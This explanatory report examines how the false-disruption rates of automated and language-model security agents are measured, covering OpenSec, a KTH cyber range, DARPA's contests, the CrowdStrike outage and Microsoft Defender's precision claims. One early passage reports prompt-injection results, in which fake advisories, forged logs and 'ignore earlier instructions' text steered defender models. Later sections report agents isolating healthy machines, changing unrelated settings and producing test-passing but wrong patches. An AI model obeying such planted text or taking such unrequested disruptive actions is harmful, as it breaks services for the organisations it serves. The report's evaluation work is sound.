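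That explanation is plausible for GPT-5.2, but it does not account for the whole table. The two models that checked most often, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made errors in more than 90% of episodes. Across all eight models, those that checked more often tended to make more errors. The measure records whether a model looked up a machine in the logs, not whether it found proof that an attacker controls the machine. The leaderboard ranks models by this measure, so the two with the highest error rates are at the top.

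Every scenario also contains planted text meant to steer the defender. Fake security advisories and forged log entries worked best, affecting 45% of Opus 4.6's episodes, 42.5% of Sonnet 4.6's, 25% of GPT-5.2's, 20% of Sonnet 4.5's and 15% each for Gemini and DeepSeek. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model, and more elaborate multi-step or multilingual attempts in at most 15%. Barnes counts a violation when a tool call contains something that appeared only in the planted text. A model that searched the logs for a planted domain name to check it would apparently count too, so the figures may overstate how often planted text caused a wrong containment.

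### How far the OpenSec rates can be trusted

These percentages are not false isolation rates, because they combine isolations with domain blocks and account resets, and some of the isolations are debatable. GPT-5.2 often isolated the second machine before the attacker reached it. This isolation was false because the machine was still healthy, but it would have blocked the attacker's next move. Isolating the same machine after the attacker reached it would be correct under the definition of a compromised device, even if the answer key listed only another machine.

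Every episode also contains an incident, so an agent that took no action would have failed every time. The blog post is therefore wrong to say that models acted in "45-97.5% of episodes they should have left alone". OpenSec shows how precisely a model acts during an attack, but provides no evidence on how often it would isolate a machine when there is no attack.

Because OpenSec's score ignores missed containment, a reader has to look at the containment rate alongside the error rate, as with Sonnet 4.5.

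The number of scenarios is unclear. The blog post lists 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but reports 40 episodes per model at the "standard" level alone. If each model played 20 scenarios twice and behaved the same way both times, the 40 episodes would provide only 20 independent results, and the interval for Sonnet 4.5 would widen to about 23–68%.

A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives much higher error rates than the table for all four models, at 97% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 3 and 90% for DeepSeek. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the scenarios or settings probably changed. Barnes also found that models took containment action less readily in early versions of the test, where the evidence lacked realistic labels for its source and reliability. Because error rates vary this much with the set-up, they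 are useful for comparing models within one run but should not be used in forecasts.

Newer models have replaced all eight. Barnes's published results stop in February 2026, and the tests of later models don't measure whether they would leave a healthy machine alone. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, several versions of GPT-5.6 and other models questions about a recorded intrusion. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points, but the models had nothing to isolate. *SecRespond* (2026) asked 23 models to examine the disks of compromised machines and write repair plans, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine.

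*SIR-Bench* (2026) comes closer because its 794 cases include false alarms. The agent it evaluated rejected 73.4% of them, within the 70–80% range the paper gives for human analysts. If such an agent isolated a machine whenever it failed to reject an alarm, about one false alarm in four would cause an outage.

Rerunning OpenSec on current models would be cheap, but its scenarios are public and may now be in the models' training data. Kassianik and colleagues took their questions from a public dataset and found that some models could answer many of them without looking at any evidence. A convincing rerun would need new scenarios, including some with no attack.

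### A cyber range with simulated employees

Nyberg and colleagues, most of them at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested agents on real software with simulated users. Their network had 37 virtual machines in a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool attacked it in 134 two-hour episodes. In some of these, simulated employees sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines. The defence agent checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but could not undo either action.

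The researchers also ran the network with no attacker, so that every alert was false. For each kind of attack behaviour they tracked, the chance of a false alert in a 30-second step was 1.7% without users, or about four false alerts in two hours, and 3.3% with users, or about eight. These are errors in the agent's input, not false isolations. They result partly from the researchers' decision to match most of the alerts they saw to some attack behaviour to avoid missing anything.

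Four automated defenders took part. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule, acting against any machine with a relevant alert. The other two used reinforcement learning and trained in a simulator, one with perfectly accurate alerts and the other with noisy alerts, of which 1% were false and 1% were missing. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job using a dashboard and a web form. Three of them faced a "guided" attacker, which took the fastest route to the payroll server, and two faced an "exploratory" attacker, which roamed more widely.

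Each compromised machine added to the attack cost at every step. Switching off a machine added its availability rating (2 to 5) to the defence cost, and blocking its traffic added half that rating. The table shows the average costs with simulated employees present; lower costs are better.

| Defender | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost | Exploratory: total |
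|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Rule-based | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained without noise | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Trained with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing beat every automated agent against the guided attacker. It also narrowly beat the human average, although the best of the three operators did better, at 2,372. The guided attacker took few valuable machines, so an agent that switched off healthy ones could easily do more damage than the attack.

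A workstation has an availability rating of 5, so switching one off for all 240 steps carries a penalty of 1,200 points. By that measure, the agent trained without noise caused as much disruption as switching off about ten workstations for the full two hours. The agent trained with noise caused disruption equivalent to switching off three and a half, and the human operators less than one.

The ranking depends on how the researchers weighted attack damage against disruption. Against the guided attacker, the agent trained with noise prevented 1,228 points of attack damage and caused 4,157 points of disruption. Attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for that agent to match doing nothing. The multiple is 5.7 for the rule-based agent and 8.1 for the one trained without noise, but only 1.1 for the human operators. A company that would lose far more from a stolen payroll database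 than from a few idle workstations might reasonably choose the agent trained with noise.

Training with noise made the largest difference between the automated agents. It cut the defence cost by 65% against the guided attacker and by 55% against the exploratory one, though the attacker did somewhat more damage. The agent trained without noise had seen only accurate alerts, so its training gave it no reason to discount any. The noisy training used a false-alert rate of 1%, less than a third of the rate on the test network with users, so a more realistic rate might have helped further. Against the exploratory attacker, the agent trained with noise was the only automated one to do better than taking no action, but its results varied widely between episodes.

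The simulated employees had a large effect too. With the guided attacker, they raised the rule-based agent's defence cost from 3,790 to 8,046 and the noise-trained agent's from 1,541 to 4,157. The attack was no wider, so most of the increase came from acting on false alerts. Adding employees changed less against the exploratory attacker, because its failed scans were already setting off alerts on employees' machines, even though it could not take them over.

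The human operators' defence costs were about a fifth of the best automated agent's. This is encouraging for human review, but five people are too few to show how a typical analyst would do. They also knew they were in a defence exercise, so they may have been faster or more attentive than an analyst on an ordinary night shift.

Nyberg and colleagues do not report what share of the agents' actions affected healthy machines. The defence cost does not give this share, because it also includes correct isolations, which interrupt work too. Their published logs cover both the attacker's and the users' activity, so another team could probably work out the share.

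### What these tests can estimate

Simulators and cyber ranges are good for comparing agents under the same conditions. The benefit of training with noise, for example, would be hard to establish on live networks, where two agents never face the same attack. Testers can also measure missed attacks, because they know about every intrusion. A company cannot use the results to predict how many false isolations to expect, because the testers decide how often attacks happen and what the legitimate users do.

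For that forecast, realistic legitimate activity matters more than a wide variety of attacks. New attacks mainly test whether the agent misses something. They can also cause false isolations, as the exploratory attacker's scans showed, but attacks are rare on most live networks. Suppose the company with 10,000 workstations has 12 intrusions a year, and the agent isolates ten healthy machines during each one. That makes 120 false isolations a year, while a false positive rate of 0.01% per host-day would cause 365 on ordinary days.

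Many tests include no periods of normal operation. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that their trials of language-model agents contained only attacks and so cannot estimate over-blocking in normal operations. Adding scripted employees helps, as the KTH study shows, but an agent can learn their fixed schedules more easily than the behaviour of a real workforce. A more demanding test would include software rollouts, emergency repairs, security scans and late-night administration. A company could base these on its own change records and logs.

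The test would also have to run for a long time. The KTH study's 134 episodes, each with 37 machines running for two hours, total only about 413 host-days. If an agent had made no mistakes, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 0.7% per host-day. On a network of 10,000 workstations, that could still mean up to about 73 false isolations a day. A simulator could cover millions of host-days quickly, but extra host-days with the same invented users would provide little evidence about habits the designers had not thought of.

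## How is damage from automatic patches and configuration changes measured?

In a cyber range, a tester can tell whether an isolation was right by checking who controlled the machine. Patches and configuration changes need a different test, because an agent can pick the right server and close a real security hole but still stop the payroll program from running. That failure may not appear until the end of the month.

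### A good target and a bad change

Isolation interrupts its target immediately and on purpose, so it is clear which machine went offline and when. A patch or configuration change should interrupt nothing beyond a short restart. Any damage may be partial, start late or appear somewhere else. Suppose an agent closes a network port on a database server on Tuesday because nothing seems to use it. The server keeps running normally, but on Saturday a backup job on another machine fails to connect, and nobody notices until someone needs the backup.

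A tester has to check that the vulnerability was real and that every legitimate service still works after the change. The natural way to measure the error rate is as the share of changes that break a service, with hours of service lost as a measure of severity. A restart that any correct patch would need is not a false disruption, though it makes sense to log how many minutes the service was down.

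Agents also have many more occasions to patch than to isolate. The company with 10,000 workstations has nine correct isolations a year, but if each workstation gets one patch a month, it has 120,000 installations a year. These provide less evidence than 120,000 independent installations would, because they involve only 12 different patches and machines with the same patch tend to fail together.

### Regression tests and what they miss

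A regression test checks that software still does what it did before a change. The tester runs a set of tests on the original program, notes which ones pass, applies the patch, and runs the tests again. Any test that used to pass and now fails counts as a regression. For a security patch, the tester also replays the attack to see whether it still works.

This is easy and automatic, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, has made it possible to measure how often patches pass the tests but are still wrong. Its entrants were autonomous systems that found and patched vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the 63 vulnerabilities from the contest's final to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running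 a model from early 2025. The agent's patches for 53 of them compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests. Experts who read those 53 patches found that 20 were wrong.

Some of the wrong patches changed what the program did. One made an image library produce incorrect colours along edges. Another rewrote the links inside an archive during unpacking, when it should only have checked that they were safe. A patch to systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines, introduced a memory leak. Such a leak can take a long time to use up the machine's memory, so a test lasting a few minutes would probably miss it.

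Team Atlanta, which won the contest, repeated the exercise with newer models in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team tried ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 crashes and reviewed all 630 results by hand. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the combination.

Many of these wrong patches would not cause an outage, because they only left the vulnerability partly open. But the most common fault was altered or broken behaviour, which the reviewers recorded 55 times among 145 wrong patches, or about once for every ten patches that passed the tests. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, and newer models have replaced all five it tested, so the current rate may well be lower. It would have to be much lower to justify installing a patch unread because it passed the tests.

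Two other 2026 papers measure patches that fail tests. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, which studies flaws in applications built around language models, reports that between 11.3% and 24.8% of failed repairs fixed the security problem but broke something harmless. *Why LLMs Fail* reports that only 24.8% of the AI-written patches it examined were fully correct and that 51.4% failed on both security and functionality. The patches' average functionality score was still 0.832 out of 1, probably because the score gives credit for every test passed, while a single failed test makes a patch count as a failure. Neither figure is enough alone, since a program that passes 83% of its tests is still unusable if people cannot log in.

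A tester can catch some of the untested changes, such as the wrong colours, by sending the same recorded requests to the old and new versions and comparing the responses. Someone still has to decide which differences the patch was supposed to make.

### Service probes and a control group

Regression tests run on a copy of the program. To measure how a change affects a live network, a company can use service probes, small scripts that behave like users. A probe might log in, look up a customer and place a test order every minute. It should run from an ordinary workstation, because a server that has just blocked its users may still look healthy when tested from the server itself. The company also needs to probe the systems that depend on the changed machine, and keep the probes running long enough to cover weekly and monthly jobs.

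Comparing results before and after the change is not enough to measure the damage, because services also fail for other reasons. A control group of similar machines without the change shows how often this happens. Suppose an agent patches 1,000 workstations chosen at random from 2,000, and over the next week a probe fails on 30 of the patched machines and 12 of the others. Without the control group, a company would blame the patch for all 30 failures, but the comparison gives an estimate of 18 extra failures per 1,000 machines, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 31 if machines fail independently.

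The comparison fails when damage spreads from one group to the other. If a patched workstation floods a shared file server, both groups lose the server, so the comparison shows no difference. For changes to shared systems, comparing whole offices or whole customers works better, although it leaves far fewer cases. The control group also has to stay vulnerable for a while, which is acceptable for a routine patch, but few companies would allow it while an attacker is exploiting the vulnerability.

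### Rollback, and the CrowdStrike outage

The rollback rate is the share of changes that someone later undoes. It is easy to collect but has the same weakness as counting early releases from isolation. People undo harmless changes out of caution and leave harmful ones they have not noticed. Suppose operators undo 40 of an agent's 2,000 changes, all of them harmful, which gives a rollback rate of 2%. If engineers then examine a random 200 of the remaining 1,960 and find that four broke something, the true rate of harmful changes is about 4%.

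Rollback time is also an imperfect measure, because withdrawing a bad change may not restore the service. On 19 July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows machines running its EDR software. The file contained a detection rule that needed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing input. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so withdrawing the file did not repair them. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

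CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online. Reporting only the 78 minutes would miss nearly all of the damage, so it would be better to record separately how long it took to notice the fault, withdraw the change and restore the last affected service.

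CrowdStrike caused the outage by releasing a defective update through its normal process, to all customers at once instead of in stages. It was not a false isolation by an AI agent, because no agent judged the machines to be compromised and nothing isolated them. It is relevant here because an autonomous agent that can change thousands of machines could cause the same kind of failure. CrowdStrike's earlier tests of this type of rule missed the problem because they always used a setting in the 21st field that matched anything, so the software never looked for the missing input. If errors are counted by the number of faulty changes, the whole outage counts as one error.

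### How DARPA's contests scored broken software

DARPA has twice had to turn all this into a score. The first time was the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose 2016 final pitted seven automated systems against each other over 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system defended a set of programs, could replace them with patched versions, and attacked its rivals' copies. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that the organisers had to measure availability because it is trivial to write a perfectly secure program that does nothing. For each program in each round, the score was

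score = availability × security × evaluation

The security score was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the system attacked successfully. The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of a functionality score and a performance score. The functionality score was based on the share of tests the replacement program passed compared with the original, and it fell quickly after the first few failures. The performance score fell once the replacement used over 5% more memory or processor time than the original. Replacing a program also set its availability to zero for one round, to represent downtime.

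These rules determine how often attacks must succeed before patching is worthwhile. Suppose 20 rounds remain and the system's own attacks earn nothing extra. An unpatched program scores 2 points in a quiet round and 1 in a round when an attack succeeds. A perfect patch scores nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other 19, for a total of 38. Patching is worthwhile only if attacks would otherwise succeed in more than 10% of rounds. If the patch slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.9, the total falls to 34.2 and the threshold rises to 29%.

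The multiplication means that good security cannot make up for a failed service, which seems right. But a penalty can also discourage a useful action. Most teams used no network filters, and some told Price and colleagues in interviews that they could not predict how much a filter would slow their services.

The AI Cyber Challenge treated broken functionality more gently. Under the scoring guide that AIxCC (2025) published for the final, a correct patch earned up to 6 points, falling to 3 by the deadline. A patch that failed the functionality tests earned nothing. The total for each challenge was then multiplied by

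accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. At 50% accuracy, a team lost only about 6% of its points. A patch that failed to fix the vulnerability counted as inaccurate, but one that compiled and then failed the functionality tests did not count at all. The organisers' reason was that developers normally submit a patch, see which tests fail and try again. That makes sense when a patch waits for approval in a code repository. On a live network, each of those free retries could be an outage.

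DARPA says the systems in its AIxCC contest together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average time to patch of 45 minutes. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), of the winning team, explain in *ATLANTIS* that people also assessed the patches by hand after the contest. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy of each team's patches.

| Team | Patches counted | Share correct |
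|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

About half of the 202 patches were correct. Among the teams that submitted many patches, the two lowest success rates came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 24%.

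None of these figures measures how often patches broke services. An incorrect patch may only have left the vulnerability open, and the scoring rules should have kept patches that failed functionality tests out of the table. Finding out how many patches failed those tests would require checking the contest's records.

### Patching during an attack

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured patching and availability together during attacks. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial hacking-practice platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The platform checked throughout whether each machine's services still worked and awarded up to 200 points for availability.

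| Result | Teams out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender patched and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| The same, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |
| Attacker gained access to the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |

Balassone and colleagues compared the defenders' rates with the attackers' 28.3% using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Defenders patched vulnerabilities significantly more often than attackers broke in (p = 0.019). The difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep services available (p = 0.81), or when they had to both keep services available and keep every intruder out (p = 0.21). The researchers conclude that how well AI defends depends on how success is defined, and that their results challenge the claim that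 AI favours attackers.

The first conclusion is well supported, since more than half of the successful patchers failed the availability requirement. The second is weaker because, with 46 teams, the results are compatible with attackers being 22 percentage points ahead of defenders who keep services running, or 14 points behind. By the design-effect formula, the 46 patching results also carry only about as much information as 33 independent ones, because both teams in a match faced the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches they either both patched something or both failed to.

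Of the 25 teams that patched, 14 (56%) lost availability points, but so did seven (33%) of the 21 teams that patched nothing. With so few teams, the gap could be chance, so the match results do not show that the 14 patches broke something. The unpatched machines are not a clean control group, because agents could change settings on them too. Defenders often altered things that were not vulnerable, such as the configuration of SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely. Those changes are false disruptions even if the patch itself was perfect.

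The all-or-nothing standard also hides large differences. Of the 14 teams that patched and lost points, five kept at least 167 of the 200 points and one kept none. A fault that the agent repaired a minute later still counts as a failure. People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents, so unattended agents might have done worse.

### A test without an availability score

Some of the same researchers later tested larger networks but no longer scored availability. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set language-model defenders against a language-model attacker on networks of up to 30 machines. They scored each run by the number of flags (planted files) the attacker captured or the number of machines it took over. With defenders present, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario.

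These results show that the defenders can stop an attacker, but they do not measure how the defenders affected other users. In one set-up, a single defender fully controlled every machine and could apply the same security settings to all of them. A defender that shut down every service on the network would have earned a perfect score, an outcome that the Cyber Grand Challenge's organisers had designed their scoring formula to prevent.

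On a simulated company network, a small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger Claude Opus 4.6, but then locked itself out. It had also failed to change the stolen passwords, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. On a real network, a change that locks out the defender could easily lock out the administrators too. The lockout would not have affected the score if the attacker had failed anyway.

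## How is the rate measured in products running on live networks?

The least disruptive way to count an agent's mistakes on a live network is to have it record what it would do without acting. Much security software has an audit mode for this. A cautious company starts in that mode, lets the agent act on a few machines, then on more, and keeps checking a sample of its actions. Few vendors publish the results of such checks, and Microsoft's best-known figure was published without the underlying counts.

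### From audit mode to full release

Microsoft gives detailed instructions for Defender's attack surface reduction rules. Each rule blocks a behaviour that attackers often use, such as an Office document launching another program. The rules do not isolate machines, but a company could introduce an isolating agent in much the same way.

Microsoft advises running most rules in audit mode for about 30 days to find the legitimate applications they would block. The administrator makes exceptions for those applications, then turns on blocking for a first "ring" of devices, starting with the rule that triggered least often. If a rule still causes trouble, the administrator adds exceptions or puts it back in audit mode. The administrator then repeats the process for later rings. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends much the same sequence.

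A 30-day trial at the company with 10,000 workstations covers 300,000 host-days, which is enough to find gross faults. If experts review every isolation the agent would have made and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.001% per host-day, or about 37 false isolations a year. But the agent would make fewer than one correct isolation in an average month, so the trial can't establish its precision. The trial would also include only one month-end and might miss the annual stocktake.

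A small ring provides much less evidence. A ring of 500 workstations produces 3,500 host-days in a week. An agent that would cause one false isolation a day across the whole company has about a 70% chance of causing none in that ring that week. A small ring is much better for detecting a fault that hits every machine at once, like CrowdStrike's. Its members should come from every department, because a ring made up of IT staff won't include the finance team's old spreadsheets.

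Operators can track what the agent did and whether each restriction is still in force. Microsoft Defender lists its automatic actions for the whole organisation in one table, and a status column, now in preview, marks each restriction as active or inactive. "Inactive" means only that the restriction has ended, so it doesn't show whether an analyst found a mistake. Defender's search tool covers only the last 30 days of raw data, so a company that wants a yearly count has to save the records as it goes. Experts still have to examine a random sample of those records for mistakes.

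### What audit mode misses

Audit mode has an advantage over live operation because the machine stays connected. If a suspicious program contacts an attacker's server an hour later, investigators learn that isolation would have been correct. This partly avoids the selective-labels problem until an analyst steps in, as analysts would be expected to do if the attack looked real.

The audit-mode log can't show what the isolation would have broken, such as a nightly job on another machine, or how the action would have interacted with other software. For example, Microsoft warns about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has a working account. Such a script may re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack. This conflict doesn't occur in audit mode, because Defender doesn't disable anything.

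Isolation can also come too late. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), Defender keeps trying for up to three days to isolate an offline device. A laptop could therefore lose its connection on Wednesday because of a decision made on Monday, even if an analyst had dismissed the alert on Tuesday.

Audit mode can also inflate the count of mistaken isolations. An agent that only records its decisions may flag the same healthy laptop every hour for a day, while a live agent would isolate it once. Testers should merge repeated decisions about one device before counting them.

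Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes a more extreme case. One rule stops programs from reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins and holds users' credentials. Many harmless programs request more access to LSASS than they need, and when the rule blocks them, they often succeed by requesting less. The rule therefore produces a great many audit events, almost all of which Microsoft considers safe to ignore. Microsoft even lets customers skip audit mode for this rule, although it lists one password-synchronisation program as incompatible with the rule. Customers could detect that problem by checking whether passwords still synchronise, but not by counting audit events.

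A company should also check that the agent really does wait for permission. Defender can contain devices without approval even at its "Semi" automation level, though the name suggests that a person approves each action. To prevent automatic containment, an administrator has to set the device group to "no automated response".

### Running suspicious work on purpose

An ordinary month may include few of the situations most likely to fool an agent. A company can create them with seeded tests, in which its own staff carry out approved work that looks like an attack. They might migrate 50,000 files to a new server, which can resemble ransomware rewriting a disk, or run remote commands on 50 workstations overnight. The testers know the work is legitimate, so any isolation it causes is a mistake unless a real intruder is also on the machine.

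If testers choose jobs at random from the company's change records, the result applies to the work the company does, rather than to whatever the testers thought would look alarming. The usual administrators should do each job with their usual accounts and tools. The agent's developers shouldn't see the list of jobs beforehand, because they could add an exception for each one. Someone who can release isolated machines should be on hand.

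Testers should count each job once, however many machines it involves. If they run 59 jobs and the agent isolates nothing, the upper bound on the false isolation rate is 5% of jobs. In a company that does 200 such jobs a year, up to ten could still cause false isolations, and one job might cause the agent to isolate 50 workstations. The rate per job can't replace the rate per host-day, which also includes mistakes during ordinary work.

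An agent that ignores every job may be switched off, or may have a blanket exception for administrators. The same series should therefore include a few authorised attacks. If the agent misses those as well, the fact that it isolated nothing during the migrations is very little evidence that it can tell legitimate work from an attack.

### What Microsoft's 99% measures

Microsoft says automatic containment maintains a confidence level of at least 99%, "based on real production data". It defines confidence as "detector precision" and classifies each detector hit (a reported attack) as a true or false positive. The denominator is therefore the number of hits, not the number of devices isolated. Microsoft also calls the measure a signal-to-noise ratio, but evidently means that at least 99 of every 100 hits are correct.

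The choice of denominator could matter a lot. Suppose 99 correct hits each cause one device to be isolated, and one false hit, triggered by a new deployment script, causes 50 to be isolated. The detector's precision is 99%, but only 99 of the 149 isolations (66%) are correct. Microsoft may count that script as 50 false hits instead of one, but it does not explain how it groups hits.

When Microsoft announced device isolation, it described the 99% slightly differently, as a threshold for the verdict of the whole system that decides on disruption. trackr.live interprets the figure as a design target for detectors, not an error rate that customers experience. That seems a little too dismissive, since Microsoft says the figure is based on production data. But trackr.live is right that Microsoft cannot promise the same rate to a company with unusual administration tools.

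Microsoft gives no numbers for its mix of machine and expert classification, but *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) gives slightly more detail on an earlier version of the claim. It describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that rates addresses, files and other items by their links to known threats. The paper reports 99% precision in disrupting attacks, which Microsoft checked through customer feedback and expert review of "thousands of incidents".

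A random sample of that size would be large enough. Thirty errors in 3,000 incidents, for example, would give a 95% interval of about 98.6% to 99.3%. But the paper gives neither count and does not explain how the experts chose the incidents. In a separate test of TITAN's ratings, the ground truth came partly from detectors with a 99% signal-to-noise ratio, so it would have included any mistakes those detectors made.

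Microsoft's selection process could also inflate the published figure. It tries detectors in audit mode and releases only those that meet its quality requirements. If the requirement were no more than one error in 100 hits, a detector with a true precision of 97% would have about a 19% chance of passing by luck. So if Microsoft tries many detectors, some of those it releases will have lower true precision than they showed in the trial. Calculating precision only from hits after release would avoid this bias. Microsoft does keep evaluating detectors in use, but does not specify which hits the published figure includes.

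Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it allows many mistakes at Microsoft's scale. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that attack disruption had in recent months disabled nearly half a million accounts it described as compromised. If 1% of those actions were wrong, about 5,000 people lost access to their accounts without good reason.

Microsoft's documentation does not give counts of hits, errors or isolations, a confidence interval, results per customer or the time from a false isolation to its release. Microsoft already has much of this information, because Defender logs every action and when it ends.

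### An alerting agent with published counts

Microsoft has been more open about its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. It uses a language model to re-examine incidents that Defender has already flagged, looking for parts of the attack that existing alerts missed. It collects related activity into a timeline, forms possible explanations, and searches for evidence for and against each. It raises an alert if it finds something new, but it does not isolate machines.

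*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports results from 120 days of live use. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts.

| Stage of the attack | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 86 | 32 | 72.9% | 64.1–80.2% |
| Execution of hostile code | 159 | 38 | 80.7% | 74.6–85.7% |
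| After the compromise | 626 | 147 | 81.0% | 78.1–83.6% |
| All | 871 | 217 | 80.1% | 77.6–82.3% |

Precision was lowest at initial access, when isolation would help most. Freitas and Gharib reviewed the false alerts and attributed most of them to ambiguous evidence, administrative work that resembled an attack, or unclear customer feedback.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for customers choosing which alerts to grade. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that feedback is sparse and do not give the total number of alerts. The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. If the 90,000 incidents in their cost analysis come from the same period, it raised at least 13,500 alerts, of which customers graded at most about 8%. If only 70% of the ungraded alerts were correct, overall precision would be about 71%, well below the published interval.

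Clustering of grades by organisation is a smaller problem. The ten organisations that contributed most supplied 23% of the grades, and the average organisation supplied about five. If grades from the same organisation have a correlation of 0.2, the design-effect formula widens the interval only to about 77–83%, or somewhat more after adjusting for the different numbers of grades each organisation supplied.

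The agent reached 97% precision in a separate test with expert graders. That test used the newer GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1, and its ten incidents were all complex attacks. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from leaving out harmless incidents.

Comparing the language-model agent's 80.1% with Microsoft's 99% would unfairly make the agent look 20 times as error-prone. The agent has the harder job of finding what other detectors missed, and an analyst can dismiss a false alert in minutes. However, the paper's sample alert recommends isolating the affected machine. If a customer wrote a script that automatically followed such recommendations, and these alerts were no more precise than the rest, about one isolation in five would be false.

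Other vendors seem to publish less than Microsoft. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* names Google Cloud, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the companies selling agents that investigate attacks, and reports that almost none has released comparable production figures. That comparison covers investigation agents, so other vendors may still have published figures for automatic isolation.

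### Which software made the block?

A company that adds its own agent to Defender has two automated systems acting on the same network. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) studied this arrangement in a laboratory with the commercial version of Defender. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool they used, so the company has a commercial interest in results that show gaps in a defence product.

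The network had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. After each NodeZero attack, a language-model agent studied the results and chose which of Defender's protective settings to change, within a fixed budget. NodeZero then attacked again. Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of trials over nine days, with 20 attacks in total. In each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the settings in one trial and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B chose them in the other, and both trials started from the same baseline attack. Defender's own automation stayed at its default level, which let it act without approval.

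After the agents began choosing settings, Defender recorded 4,758 blocks. Rules the agents had turned on produced 51 of them (1.1%), and Defender's automation produced the other 4,707. Counting every block as the agents' work would have credited them with about 93 times as many blocks as they caused, and a count of wrongful blocks could be inflated in the same way.

The 1.1% probably understates the agents' share, because Defender records the two types of block differently. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* explains that the search tool shows rule events only once per process per hour. If a rule stops one program 40 times in an hour, the tool shows one event. Containment records have no such limit, and each one is a blocked attempt, not a new decision to contain someone. Prinos and Brush found that the automation restricted essentially only the account from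 which NodeZero started, so a few decisions may have produced thousands of records.

Hourly recording also makes it hard to match blocks to attacks by time. The two rules that the agents mainly used logged no blocks within a minute of a matching NodeZero action, and median delays ranged from 8 to 24 minutes. A tester could easily conclude that the rules had missed the attack, or match a block to the wrong event.

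One of those two was the rule that protects LSASS. It fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials, but Prinos and Brush found that it mostly fired on ordinary Windows activity. They give two breakdowns of the events. In one, 69% came from svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, 7% from Microsoft's cloud-management software, and the rest from other programs, including PowerShell. In the other, svchost.exe accounts for 89% and the cloud-management software for the remaining 11%. Attackers use PowerShell too, so the first breakdown does not show that every event was harmless.

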